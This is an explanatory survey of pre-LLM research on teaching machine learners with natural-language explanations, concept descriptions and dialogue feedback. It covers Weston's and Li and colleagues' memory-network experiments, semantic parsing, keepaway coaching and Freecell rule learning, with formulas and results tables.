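# Learning from natural-language explanations and dialogue feedback before large language models

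## Why researchers tried to teach machines with words

Learning from natural-language explanations and dialogue feedback is a branch of machine learning in which people teach a program with ordinary sentences as well as labels or numerical scores. A sentence may give the reason for a label, describe a category, reply to something the program produced in conversation, or point out a mistake in its output. Most of the early work dates from about 2004 to 2022, and much of it grew out of dissatisfaction with the usual way of training a classifier.

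A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as an email filter that marks each message as safe or as phishing (a message that tricks the reader into giving away passwords or money). To build one, people usually start by reading emails one at a time and marking each as phishing or safe. The marked emails are labeled data, and the much larger set that nobody has marked is unlabeled data. A training procedure then adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The developer tests the classifier on labeled emails that were not used in training.

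The share of correct answers is a poor measure for this test, because phishing is rare. Suppose 80 of 1,000 test emails are phishing. A filter that passes everything as safe is right 92% of the time and useless. Researchers therefore often report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged emails that really are phishing) and recall (the share of phishing emails that the filter flags):

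F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a filter should flag 80 emails, and it flags 100, 60 of them correctly, its precision is 60/100 = 0.60, its recall is 60/80 = 0.75 and its F1 score is about 0.67. A filter that flags nothing scores 0. Some papers multiply the score by 100.

### The one-bit argument

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. A phishing label can therefore carry one bit at most, and it usually carries less, because anyone could have guessed the answer for most emails. If a share p of the emails is phishing, the average label carries

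H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits. That comes to 1 bit when p is one half and to about 0.4 bits when p is 0.08. Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues (2018), in *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations*, had exactly this share of positives in one of their test sets, where the task was to find married couples in news sentences. They set the single bit against the annotator's effort. Someone who labels an email has already read and understood it, and has perhaps noticed the odd sender and the request for an account number, but the training data keep only "phishing".

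In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) wrote that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot, roughly speaking, exceed the number of those signals. His example was a child who has to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing and receives a blow for every wrong guess. He proposed using rewards and punishments to teach the machine to obey orders in a symbolic language, so that it would then need far fewer of them.

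Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, made the same complaint about how large language models are trained. Developers often have a model write a complete answer and then mark it right or wrong, which gives the model one bit of feedback however long the answer is. Song and colleagues place written comments between this mark and a full worked solution, which contains far more information but is harder to obtain.

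The argument shows only that a label can add a limited amount of information. The learner also receives the email itself, and with enough labels a good training procedure can work out which phrases tend to appear in phishing emails without anyone pointing to them. An informative sentence also doesn't help a program that can't extract the information. So the case for words is strongest where labels are scarce, and only experiments can show how large the gain is.

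### Four kinds of verbal teaching

An *explanation of one label* accompanies a particular example. The teacher labels an email and adds "this is a phishing email because it asks for your bank account number". *Joint Concept Learning and Semantic Parsing from Natural Language Explanations* (Srivastava, Labutov and Mitchell, 2017) introduces the problem with this sentence, although its experiments used everyday kinds of email such as meeting requests and reminders. The labeled email can be used to test a program's reading of the explanation. If that reading would make the email safe, the program has probably misread the sentence.

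With a *description of a concept*, the teacher talks about the whole category: "phishing emails usually ask for a password and threaten to close your account". Srivastava and colleagues argued that this is how people instruct one another. A professor who wants an assistant to sort her mail would say that certain inquiries usually seek a postdoc position and include a CV, rather than label scores of examples. Many such categories matter to only one person, so nobody will collect thousands of labels for them. Some researchers removed the labeled examples entirely. Menon, Ghosh and Srivastava (2022), in *CLUES*, contrasted learning a category from labeled examples with learning it purely from language, and Srivastava, Labutov and Mitchell (2018), in *Zero-shot Learning of Classifiers from Natural Language Quantification*, used the difference between words like "usually" and "always". But without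 any labeled emails, a system has no examples for checking its interpretation of a description.

A *reply in conversation* comes after the program has given an answer. For example, a user asks whether a message is safe, the program says it is, and the user writes back, "No, it asks for your password." The user may not intend to teach. Weston (2016), in *Dialog-based Language Learning*, argued that any reply from a conversation partner probably contains a useful training signal, and he constructed ten forms of supervision to find out which ones a program could learn from. In some, the teacher only says "No, that's incorrect", while in others the teacher gives the right answer, a hint or a reason. In one example about people moving around a house, the learner wrongly places John in the hallway, and the teacher replies that this is wrong because John moved to the bathroom.

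A *correction of an output* is a comment on an output that is longer than a yes or a no. Suppose the email filter also writes a one-line summary for the user, "Your bank needs you to confirm your card." The teacher might comment, "The sender is not your bank, so call this a fake request." Ling and Fidler (2017), in *Teaching Machines to Describe Images via Natural Language Feedback*, collected such comments on image captions, for instance "There is a dog on a sidewalk, not a cat." They argued that a sentence like this is a much stronger signal than a number because it can locate the mistake and suggest the repair. A score of 0.4 for the whole summary doesn't show which words lowered it, a difficulty known in machine learning as the credit assignment problem.

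Explanations and dialogue feedback can overlap. "No, it asks for your password" is a reply that also explains why the right label is phishing. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes explanations, which describe why a labeled output is correct, from feedback, which describes how to improve an output that may not be. This distinction is useful in practice because an explanation comes with the right answer, whereas after feedback someone or something still has to produce it.

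### How a sentence becomes training

A classifier that computes with numbers cannot use a sentence as it stands. One solution is a semantic parser, a program that translates a sentence into a logical form, meaning a formal expression that a computer can evaluate as true or false of an example. Take "The subject contains the word password", which differs by one word from an illustration in the 2017 paper by Srivastava and colleagues. Three rules, much simpler than those of a working parser, are enough:

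- "the subject" becomes `subject`, the email's subject line;
- "the word X" becomes `stringVal('X')`, a piece of text;
- a part of the email, followed by "contains" and a piece of text, becomes `getPhraseMention(part, text)`, a test for whether the text occurs in that part.

The parser works upwards from the smallest pieces. "The subject" gives `subject`, and "the word password" gives `stringVal('password')`. The sentence now has the shape that the last rule requires, so the parser combines the pieces into

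`getPhraseMention(subject, stringVal('password'))`

A computer can run this expression on any email. The result is true for the subject line "Your password expires today" and false for "Lunch on Friday?"

Real grammars have many more rules, and some of them compete. "Subject" can also mean the topic of a message, so a further rule might turn "the subject" into `body`, the main text, and the parser would then have two candidate readings. Liang (2016), in *Learning Executable Semantic Parsers for Natural Language Understanding*, describes the common way to choose. Every rule has a weight, the score of a reading d is the sum of the weights of the rules behind it, and the probability of the reading is

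p(d) = exp(score(d)) / Σ exp(score(d′)),

where the sum runs over all candidate readings. If the subject-line rule has weight +1, the main-text rule −1 and every other rule 0, the two readings get probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. Training sets the weights. Early parsers needed sentences that experts had paired with the correct logical forms, while later ones could learn from the correct final answers alone, which are much easier to collect.

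Weston's dialogue experiments trained a learner directly on words, without logical forms, and compared different training rules. In imitation learning, the program learns to reproduce the answers in example data, as an ordinary classifier learns to reproduce labels. In reinforcement learning, a program adjusts its behaviour to maximise its expected reward, a number that marks how good an answer was. Reward-based imitation is a simpler, related method that imitates only the answers with a positive reward. So if the filter wrongly calls a message safe, this method discards the whole episode, including the user's remark about the password. Forward prediction uses the remark by training the program to predict the teacher's reply to a given answer.

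Pretrained language models changed what a program could do with a comment. Such a model is a neural network that developers train on a very large body of text, typically to predict the next word, before anyone chooses a particular task for it. Fine-tuning means continuing that training on a smaller, chosen set of data. The larger models can follow written instructions, so a teacher can give them a comment as plain text without also supplying a grammar or a list of predicates.

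Critique-based fine-tuning applies this ability to corrections. A model answers a request, and a person or another model writes a critique, a free-form comment on what is right or wrong in the answer. A language model then receives the request, answer and critique and writes a revised answer, called a refinement. The developers fine-tune the original model to produce the refinement from the request alone. Scheurer and colleagues introduced this procedure in 2022 and tested it on summaries of Reddit posts. A larger follow-up, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023), justified it with a version of the one-bit argument, saying that language models usually get feedback as a choice between two outputs, and each choice conveys little about what people want. *More Than a Score* (2026) distinguishes training on verbal feedback from methods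 in which a model revises its answer on the spot without changing its parameters.

### Noise, grounding and scale

Each of these methods has to cope with the same three difficulties.

Explanations can be wrong, and programs can misread them. Most of the readings that simple parsers produced were wrong. When Hancock and colleagues ran theirs on 30 explanations for each of three tasks, between 10% and 23% of the candidate readings were correct before any filtering. People make mistakes too. Ling and Fidler asked one group of annotators to mark faulty captions and another to describe the faults, and some of the second group found nothing wrong. A teacher's mistaken sentence can do more damage than a wrong label, since a mistaken rule about phishing may affect every email it matches.

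Grounding is what ties words to the task. In Liang's account of semantic parsers, a symbol such as `primes` has no meaning until a computer evaluates it in some context, where it picks out the numbers 2, 3, 5 and so on. In the phishing case, `subject` means something because every email has a subject line. A semantic parser can't use words that have no counterpart among the program's symbols. About a quarter of the statements that Srivastava and colleagues gathered for their 2017 study went beyond their logical language, including the remark that certain emails come from "weird addresses", and their parser in effect ignored them. A pretrained language model has no such list of symbols, so it will accept "weird addresses", but it is much harder to check what, if anything, the phrase has become tied to.

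Explanations take longer to collect than labels, but a label applies to only one example, while an explanation can apply to many. Hancock and colleagues needed about as much time to collect 30 explanations as 60 labels, so an explanation saves time only if it is worth more than two labels. Semantic parsers also need someone to write a logical language and a vocabulary of trigger words for each new subject area, although that work can then serve many categories in the area. Critiques need no such vocabulary, but people still have to write them. Scheurer and colleagues reported spending $40,000 on data collection and human evaluation in their 2023 study. The sentence about bank account numbers can be checked against every unlabeled email in the archive, but it won't catch phishing emails that ask for gift cards instead.

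## Dialogue experiments with scripted and paid teachers

Researchers testing whether a program can learn from a teacher's replies have good reason to script the teacher first. A script gives the same kind of reply every time and never makes a mistake, so they can change one feature of the teaching and measure the effect. Weston ran experiments of this kind at Facebook AI Research in 2016. He and four colleagues there then let the learner give its own answers and hired people to replace the scripted teacher.

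### Ten kinds of reply

Weston started from two existing sets of questions. bAbI consists of short stories from a simulated world, with questions that can each be answered from a single sentence of the story. In one story, Mary goes to the hallway, John moves to the bathroom, Mary travels to the kitchen, and the learner has to answer where Mary is. He used 1,000 of these questions for training and another 1,000 for testing. MovieQA has about 96,000 training questions about films, such as "Who directed the film White Elephant?", and a database of about 85,000 facts that the learner can search for the answer.

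Weston turned each question into a short conversation in which a teacher asks, a student answers and the teacher replies. He produced the student's answers with a fixed policy, not with the program being trained. The policy gives the right answer with probability 50%, 10% or 1% and otherwise guesses at random. The lower settings imitate a beginner, who is nearly always wrong. The program then learned from the finished conversations.

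Four of the ten conditions differ in what the teacher says after a mistake: a bare "no" in one of six stock phrases, the right answer ("No, the answer is kitchen"), a hint ("No, they are downstairs") or the fact in the story that settles the question. In two more, the student asks "Can you help me?" after a mistake, and the teacher gives either the answer or a relevant fact. A baseline condition contains only an expert student's right answers, without replies, and a mixed condition combines these conversations with ones where the teacher says only whether the answer is right. In the remaining two, the teacher still corrects mistakes, but Weston withheld some or all of the rewards.

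A reward here is a signal outside the text, which Weston compared to a nod of the head. The student gets one for every right answer in most conditions, for only half of them in one condition, and for none in another. He called the last condition "No Feedback", which is misleading because the teacher's text still contains the correct answer whenever the student is wrong.

### Three training rules for the same conversation

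The learner was a memory network, a neural network that stores a list of sentences and picks out the ones relevant to a question. It represents each word as a vector (a list of numbers) and each sentence as the sum of its word vectors. It compares the question with every stored sentence and converts the match scores into weights that add up to 1. It then adds the weighted sum of the sentence vectors to the question vector and repeats the comparison with the result. For "Where is Mary?", most of the weight should end up on "Mary travelled to the kitchen".

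This process leaves a vector u, which combines the question with what the network found in the story. The network compares u with the vector yᵢ of each candidate answer and gives that answer the probability

pᵢ = exp(u·yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(u·yⱼ)

The answer with the highest probability is the network's answer. Weston's training rules differ in what they do with p.

Imitation learning reduces −ln pₐ, where a is the answer the student gave in the conversation. If the student said "bedroom" when Mary was in the kitchen, training still raises the probability of "bedroom". Imitation therefore works when the student is an expert, but otherwise it trains the model to repeat the student's mistakes.

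Reward-based imitation applies the same formula, but only to conversations that received a reward. If nine answers in ten are wrong, the model trains on about one conversation in ten and on none of the corrections.

Forward prediction uses p to predict the teacher's reply, which is similar to training a language model to write the critique that an answer received. Weston also tested combining forward prediction with reward-based imitation. The network takes one training step for each objective on each conversation, and both steps adjust the same parameters.

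### Forward prediction with numbers

To predict the teacher's reply, the network has to take the student's answer into account. Weston added one more comparison for this purpose, over the candidate answers:

o = Σᵢ pᵢ (yᵢ + β·[a = yᵢ])

The bracket equals 1 for the answer that the student gave and 0 for all the others. β is a vector that the network learns, and it works as a mark on the chosen answer. Multiplying out the sum gives

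o = Σᵢ pᵢ yᵢ + pₐ β

The first term is an average of all candidate answers, weighted by the probability the network gives each one. The student's answer affects only the second term, which is the mark multiplied by the probability the network gives that answer.

Suppose the story has four places and the network's probabilities are 0.8 for "kitchen", 0.1 for "bedroom", 0.06 for "hallway" and 0.04 for "bathroom". The network adds 0.8β to the blend if the student answered "kitchen", but only 0.1β if the student answered "bedroom". A large multiple of β therefore means that the network gave the student's answer a high probability.

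The network then computes u′ = R(o + u), where R is a matrix that it also learns, and scores each possible reply by comparing u′ with the reply's vector r:

P(reply k) = exp(u′·rₖ) / Σⱼ exp(u′·rⱼ)

If "yes" and "no" are the only possible replies, the logarithm of the odds in favour of "yes" is a straight line in pₐ:

ln [P(yes) / P(no)] = c + g·pₐ

Here c = (r_yes − r_no)·R(u + Σᵢ pᵢ yᵢ) is the part of the log-odds that doesn't depend on the student's answer, and g = (r_yes − r_no)·Rβ measures how far the mark shifts the prediction towards "yes". With c = −4.5 and g = 10, for example, the log-odds are −4.5 + 8 = 3.5 when the student said "kitchen", so the network predicts "yes" with a probability of 97%. When the student said "bedroom", the log-odds are −4.5 + 1 = −3.5 and the probability is 3%.

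A network that has learned nothing about the story gives each place a probability of 0.25. The mark then has the same size whatever the student said, so the network predicts the same reply probabilities each time. If half of the student's answers are right, its lowest possible average loss is −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69 per reply, which it reaches by predicting "yes" and "no" with equal probability. The better network's loss is only −ln 0.97 ≈ 0.03. To reduce its loss, the untrained network has to give right answers a higher probability than wrong ones, which requires using the story to locate Mary. The correction to its parameters passes back through p to the word vectors that determine which sentences it attends to. After training, Weston removed the layers that predict replies, leaving an ordinary question-answering network.

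This is why forward prediction can work although the network gets no signal that "yes" is better than "no". Weston argued that nobody can predict whether a teacher will say "right" or "wrong" without knowing the right answer. The formula shows one limit to this argument. With only two possible answers, a network that put 0.9 on the wrong one could predict the replies equally well by learning a negative g, so that a large mark goes with "no". With four places this reversed solution is weaker, because the network would have to spread its probability over three wrong places. The mark would then differ by only about 0.33 between right and wrong answers, compared with up to 1 for a network that had found the right place.

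A correction removes the ambiguity because it names the place. The network can use the blend of candidate answers to prefer "No, the answer is kitchen" to "No, the answer is hallway", since the blend is mostly "kitchen" when p is 0.8 for that place. The network then learns more from a student's mistake than from a right answer, which brings only praise.

### Results with the scripted teacher

The table shows the percentage of bAbI test questions that the network answered correctly in eight of Weston's conditions. The three figures in each cell are for student answers that were right 50%, 10% and 1% of the time.

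| Teacher's reply to a mistake | Reward-based imitation | Forward prediction | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" only | 99 / 92 / 91 | 93 / 54 / 30 | 99 / 92 / 96 |
| Correct answer | 99 / 96 / 92 | 99 / 96 / 99 | 99 / 100 / 98 |
| Hint | 99 / 91 / 90 | 97 / 99 / 66 | 99 / 100 / 100 |
| Supporting fact | 100 / 96 / 83 | 98 / 99 / 100 | 100 / 99 / 100 |
| Correct answer, half the rewards | 98 / 81 / 59 | 100 / 100 / 99 | 99 / 100 / 99 |
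| Correct answer, no rewards | 20 / 22 / 29 | 100 / 98 / 99 | 98 / 99 / 99 |
| Correct answer, on request | 99 / 89 / 83 | 23 / 15 / 21 | 95 / 90 / 84 |
| Supporting fact, on request | 99 / 96 / 84 | 23 / 30 / 48 | 97 / 95 / 91 |

Without rewards, reward-based imitation has no examples to imitate and scores between 20% and 29%, the level of guessing. Forward prediction scores between 98% and 100% on the same conversations. Weston found this result the most surprising, but it depends on the teacher's corrections. When the teacher said only yes or no, forward prediction fell from 93% to 54% and then to 30% as the student's answers got worse. If nearly every answer is wrong, a network can predict nearly every reply by always predicting "no", without learning where Mary is.

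Reward-based imitation reached 91% at the 1% setting, more than one would expect if only ten of 1,000 answers earned a reward. This is probably because the stories contain only a handful of places, so some of the student's random guesses were also right and earned a reward.

Forward prediction failed when the student had to ask for help. The student asks "Can you help me?" after giving its answer and before receiving the useful part of the reply, but Weston's network was set up to link the reply to the utterance directly before it. Forward prediction also scored no better than 30% when the training data contained only an expert's answers, since there were no replies to predict.

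Weston suspected that his student made the problem easier by spreading its wrong answers evenly over the places. He changed the 50% policy so that half of its wrong answers were "bathroom", whatever the story said. With yes/no replies, forward prediction then fell from 93% to 68%. A network can now predict many of the "no" replies from the word "bathroom" alone, without learning to read the story. People's mistakes are not evenly spread either, so this result is a better guide to performance outside the simulation.

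The film questions were harder. A network that trained on the right answer to every question scored 80%. Averaged over the ten conditions, the scores were:

| Student's answers right | Imitation | Reward-based imitation | Forward prediction | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52 | 52 | 52 | 69 |
| 10% | 36 | 38 | 45 | 60 |
| 1% | 34 | 34 | 40 | 50 |

Combining rewards and replies scored, on average, 10 to 17 points higher than the better single method. But when there were no rewards and the student was right 1% of the time, the combination scored 50%, while forward prediction alone scored 58%.

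Weston's paper appeared at NIPS 2016, and its reviews are public. One reviewer wrote that the introduction claimed language learning while the experiments measured question answering, and recommended calling the method "feedback driven QA". The objection is fair, because the network chooses a word from a list of candidates and never has to compose a sentence or follow a conversation over several turns. Another reviewer pointed out that the learner only watches a different student. It therefore doesn't learn to ask for help, even in the conditions where the student does.

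A third reviewer argued that "right" and "wrong" are themselves a kind of reward, and that real users often don't say either. This is true of the yes/no replies, but a correction contains more information than a reward, and at the 1% setting learning from corrections reached 99% while learning from rewards reached 30%. Another reviewer noticed a gap on the film questions that is harder to explain. The teacher's corrections contain the right answer, yet the combined method reached 69% where ordinary training on right answers reached 80%. This network evidently learned less from the same information when it was inside a sentence such as "No, the answer is Timothy Dalton". The reviews also noted that bAbI scores that should all have been at chance level varied from 20% to 29%, so differences of a few points there mean little.

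### Training on the learner's own answers

A fixed student is convenient, but it requires someone who already knows the answers and can make it right exactly 10% of the time. In *Dialogue Learning with Human-in-the-Loop*, Li, Miller and colleagues (2016) removed the fixed student and had the learner, a memory network like Weston's, answer the questions itself. The network starts with random parameters, trains on the teacher's replies to its answers, and then answers the next questions. Its own answers therefore determine which replies it can learn from.

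They considered the same ten kinds of reply and reported most fully on the one in which the teacher corrects wrong answers and rewards half of the right ones. To make the learner try new answers, they had it answer at random with probability ε and otherwise give the answer it rated highest. They also compared reward-based imitation with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns from unrewarded answers as well as rewarded ones. The two performed about equally when ε was well chosen. Without random answers, reward-based imitation could get stuck on a few answers that had once earned a reward and never discover the others.

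The number of conversations the learner collected between updates made little difference to the results. This mattered for the next step because collecting replies from people in large batches is much easier than having each person wait for the network to update. The researchers therefore also ran the simulation in rounds. In each round, the learner answered every training question, collected the replies and trained until it stopped improving. The table gives its accuracy on the bAbI test questions after each of six rounds.

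| Training rule | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-based imitation | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Forward prediction | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Forward prediction, balanced | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Forward prediction, ε = 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| Forward prediction, ε = 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
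| Both rules together | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

Forward prediction solved the task in the first round, while reward-based imitation needed four. But forward prediction collapsed from 1.00 to 0.30 in the fourth round, recovered in the fifth and collapsed again in the sixth. Li and colleagues traced this to the success of the third round. Once the learner answers almost everything correctly, nearly every reply is some form of "yes", which the learner can predict without looking at its answers. In the formula above, training then only has to make c large, and the probabilities p can drift without raising the error. After the collapse, the learner gives many wrong answers, and the teacher's corrections again give it something to learn from.

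This is the opposite of the problem in Weston's yes/no condition at 1%, where nearly every reply was "no". In both cases the replies carry little information because they hardly vary, and the one-bit argument applies to them as it does to labels.

One fix was to balance the training data. The researchers kept all past conversations, picked a type of reply at random, and then picked a conversation that contained it. This kept corrections from the early rounds in the training data after the learner had stopped making mistakes. With balancing, accuracy never fell below 0.97. Random exploration also worked, because a learner that gives random answers half the time keeps receiving corrections. Giving random answers a quarter of the time didn't prevent the collapse in the fourth round.

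The exact threshold for ε is uncertain, though. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with a reward for every right answer. Forward prediction ignores rewards, so this should not have affected it, but this time ε = 0.25 was enough, with accuracy between 0.88 and 0.99. Plain forward prediction collapsed again, to 0.19 in the second round. The collapse is therefore consistent, but its timing and the amount of exploration needed to prevent it probably vary by chance from run to run.

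Combining the two training rules prevented the collapse without the need for balancing or random answers. Reward-based imitation has little to learn from while the learner is mostly wrong, whereas forward prediction has little to learn from while the learner is mostly right. The combination is attractive for chatbots that learn from their users, who would not tolerate random answers half the time.

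### Replies from paid workers

Li and colleagues then replaced the script with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Workers wrote questions about films, and the researchers trained a network on 1,000 of them with the correct answers. The network answered 10,000 more, and workers replied to each answer in their own words. Their replies were much more varied than the script's. When the network answered "supermarket" to a question about films set around a supermarket, a worker wrote, "There were many options and this one was not among them." Another explained that the network had given a genre when the question asked for a writer, then named two possible writers.

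The workers didn't have to know anything about films. The researchers gave them the question, the correct answers and the network's answer, asked for a short reply in the role of the teacher, and threatened to reject work that repeated the same phrases. The experiment therefore tests whether a network can learn from varied wording, but not what happens when teachers are mistaken or, like most people who ask a question, don't know the answer.

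The researchers gave a reward to a fraction of the right answers among the 10,000 and tested the networks on about 8,000 further questions.

| Training rule | No rewards | 10% | 50% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-based imitation | 0.333 | 0.340 | 0.365 | 0.375 |
| Forward prediction | 0.358 | 0.358 | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| Both together | 0.431 | 0.438 | 0.443 | 0.441 |

Without rewards, reward-based imitation can learn only from the 1,000 labeled questions, so its score of 0.333 is the baseline. Forward prediction alone scores 2.5 percentage points higher, and the two methods combined score almost 10 points higher. Rewarding every correct answer raises the combined score by only one more point. The 1,000 labeled questions seem to be enough for the network to make use of the replies.

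Li and colleagues also trained the network on right answers alone. It scored 0.429 with 5,000 labeled questions and 0.476 with 10,000. The combined method scored 0.431 with 1,000 labels and 10,000 replies, so the replies helped about as much as 4,000 extra labels. This was an inefficient way to collect data, because a reply took a worker longer to write than a label would have, and the right answer was already on the worker's screen. But where people already talk to a program, as they do with a chatbot, the replies take no extra work to collect.

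The researchers also trained on scripted replies to the same 10,000 answers in place of the workers' replies. Without rewards, the combined method scored 0.382 with scripted yes/no replies, 0.431 with the workers' replies and 0.473 with scripted clean corrections. Forward prediction on its own scored only 0.188 with yes/no replies, well below the starting point of 0.333. In this test, the content of the replies made more difference than whether a person or a script wrote them.

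A second round of 10,000 questions, this time with scripted replies that mixed corrections and yes/no feedback, raised the best network's accuracy from 0.478 to about 0.50. The amount of random exploration had almost no effect. The network was still wrong about half the time, so it received plenty of corrections and was not yet at risk of the collapse seen in the bAbI experiments.

### Letting the learner ask questions

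In all these experiments the teacher responds only after the learner has answered, but a student who doesn't understand a question can also ask about it first. The same group tested this in a second 2016 paper, *Learning through Dialogue Interactions by Asking Questions* (Li, Miller and colleagues), which made nine tasks out of film questions, each with an obstacle that the learner could overcome by asking.

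In two tasks, the teacher's question contains misspellings that the learner has never seen, such as "movvie" and "sttar". The learner can ask "What do you mean?" or suggest a corrected version of the question. In two others, the learner has all the facts but may fail to find the relevant one. It can ask the teacher to point out that fact or ask whether a particular fact is relevant. In the last five, the researchers hid some of the facts from the learner, for example everything about Tom Hanks. The learner can say "I don't know. What's the answer?" The teacher gives the answer, and after five unrelated questions and answers, asks the original question again.

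In most of the experiments, the researchers also scripted the learner's side of the training conversations and made half of its final answers correct. They trained the learner on conversations in which the student either always or never asked questions, then tested it with and without the chance to ask. The table gives accuracy on four of the tasks for a version of the memory network that represents each word partly by its neighbours, which helps it handle unfamiliar words.

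| Obstacle | Never asks | Asks in training and test | Asks in training only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelled question, asks for a paraphrase | 0.754 | 0.889 | 0.640 |
| Unsure which fact matters, asks about one | 0.888 | 0.987 | 0.852 |
| No facts about the person in the question | below 0.01 | 0.639 | below 0.01 |
| The one fact that links question and answer is missing | 0.339 | 0.884 | 0.154 |

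The main finding was that asking questions helped, and in tasks with hidden facts it was often the only way to get an answer. The last column shows that a learner trained with questions but tested without them did no better, and usually did worse, than one that had never asked. Li and colleagues compared it to a student who has come to depend on the teacher. The gains therefore came from information the teacher supplied during the test conversation, and there is no sign that asking made the learner better at film questions in general. Training on an even mixture of conversations with and without questions avoided most of the loss. On misspelled questions, a learner trained this way scored 0.751 without asking and 0.846 when it could ask.

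The researchers also added forward prediction when training the plain version of the network. Accuracy rose from 0.660 to 0.742 when the facts about the person in the question were missing, but fell from 0.373 to 0.320 when the learner had to suggest a corrected question.

In a separate experiment the learner had to decide for itself when to ask. A right final answer earned +1 and a wrong one −1, and a question cost a fixed amount between 0 and 2, which represents the teacher's patience. If the learner is right with probability p without asking and q after asking, its expected reward is 2p − 1 in the first case and 2q − 1 − cost in the second. Asking pays as long as

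cost < 2(q − p)

A learner that would always be wrong without help and is right 90% of the time with it should ask whenever the penalty for asking is below 1.8. If it would be right 85% of the time without help, it should ask only when the penalty is below 0.1. The trained learners followed this pattern. Those with missing facts or misspelled questions always asked when the penalty was low and kept asking at higher penalties than well-informed learners did. Their accuracy dropped once the penalty was high enough to make them stop.

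Li and colleagues collected about 10,000 training dialogues from Mechanical Turk workers for each of two tasks. The workers wrote the teacher's questions and replies, but the learner's questions kept their fixed form. Accuracy rose from 0.712 to 0.774 when the learner could ask whether a fact was relevant. When the linking fact was missing, accuracy rose from 0.308 to 0.797 if the learner could ask for the answer. The researchers ran each experiment ten times and reported the best result, so the scores are somewhat inflated, but the second gain is far too large for this to explain.

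When the learner was trained instead on more than 100,000 simulated dialogues and tested on the workers' questions, it scored 0.714 and 0.788 on the two tasks. Training on the smaller set of human dialogues gave better results on both tasks, though only slightly on the second, and training on the two sets together gave the best results, 0.792 and 0.825. Here too the workers could see the correct answers when they replied. In the task with the missing fact, a worker had given the learner the answer a few exchanges earlier, in a sentence such as "Extreme Ops or The I Inside is the right answer", and the learner still failed to recover it about one time in five.

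## Classifiers taught by describing a concept

In the dialogue experiments, each reply from the teacher concerned one answer, but a description of a concept applies to every example, so misreading it does more damage. Training a parser on expert-written logical forms can also take more work than labeling the examples. Between 2004 and 2018, several groups looked for ways to learn from descriptions with less work.

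### Soccer advice and solitaire rules

Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues (2004), in *Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice*, wanted to let people coach a program while it learned by reinforcement. They tested this in keepaway, a small part of the RoboCup robotics competition's simulated soccer game. Three players try to keep the ball from two opponents on a field 20 metres square. The player with the ball can hold it or pass to either teammate, and the program earns a constant reward for every moment its team keeps the ball. It learns to estimate how long the team will keep the ball after each action, and usually picks the action with the highest estimate.

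A coach's rule might be "If no opponents are within 8 metres, hold the ball." Whenever the condition is true, a separate component adds 2 to the estimate for the recommended action. If a rule advises against an action, the component subtracts 2 instead:

value(situation, action) = learned estimate + advice

Suppose the learned estimates are 10 for holding and 11 for passing. Without advice the player passes, but the rule adds 2 points to holding, raising it to 12, so the player holds. Training was meant to correct bad advice by lowering the learned estimate for holding until the reduction cancelled the extra 2 points. In the slides for a talk on the project, however, Kuhlmann listed unlearning bad advice among the future improvements.

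The researchers compared four rules, each tested in five training runs, with five runs without advice. The rule about holding the ball consistently lengthened possession, and so did a rule to pass to a teammate in a quarter of the field with no opponents. A rule to pass when the lane to a teammate was open helped less, and a rule against passing along the edges seemed to help in only one run. The players ended up better but did not learn faster, which surprised the researchers. Combining rules usually worked less well than using one alone, perhaps because rules that recommended different actions cancelled each other out.

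The players received these rules in a formal coaching language, not in English. Kuhlmann and colleagues trained and tested the English parser separately, with no feedback from play on the field. They took 500 formal statements that teams had written for a coaching competition and put them into English themselves. The parser learned from most of these pairs and translated about a third of the remaining English sentences into the coaching language completely correctly.

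In 2011, Goldwasser and Roth, in *Learning from Natural Instructions*, joined the two parts by training the parser on whether its readings worked. Their program had to decide which moves are legal in the card game Freecell. One instruction was "You can move any of the top cards to an empty freecell", where a freecell is a space that holds a single card. The correct reading is

move(a₁, a₂) ← card(a₁) ∧ top(a₁, x₁) ∧ freecell(a₂) ∧ empty(a₂)

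In words, moving a₁ to a₂ is legal if a₁ is a card, a₁ is on top of its pile, a₂ is a freecell and a₂ is empty. A parser could easily leave out the last condition, and the program would then put cards on occupied cells.

To catch such mistakes, the researchers gave the program a few labeled moves for each rule. The longer 2014 version of the paper used five legal and five illegal moves, and a reading passed only if it classified all ten correctly. When a reading failed but the program had already found a passing one for the same sentence, it shifted the parser's weights towards the passing reading. If it had none, it lowered the weights of all the choices in the failed reading, since it couldn't tell which one was wrong. This is the credit assignment problem again, and Goldwasser and Roth reduced it by penalizing choices less if they had often appeared in passing readings. For example, if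 the parser reads "New York" as the city and the answer is wrong, the penalty falls mostly on that choice and much less on reading "largest" as `Largest`, which has appeared in many correct readings.

Ten moves are too few to learn a rule from, but they can reveal a bad interpretation of one. An interpretation that accepted or rejected moves at random would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right.

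The 2014 experiments covered ten rules from several solitaire games, with ten wordings of each. The test used 900 further moves per rule, half of them legal, so guessing would score 0.50. Training raised accuracy on the freecell rule from 0.76 to 0.948. On a harder rule, which requires a card to differ in colour from the card below it and be adjacent in value, accuracy rose only from 0.536 to 0.641, so the parser must still have misread many wordings.

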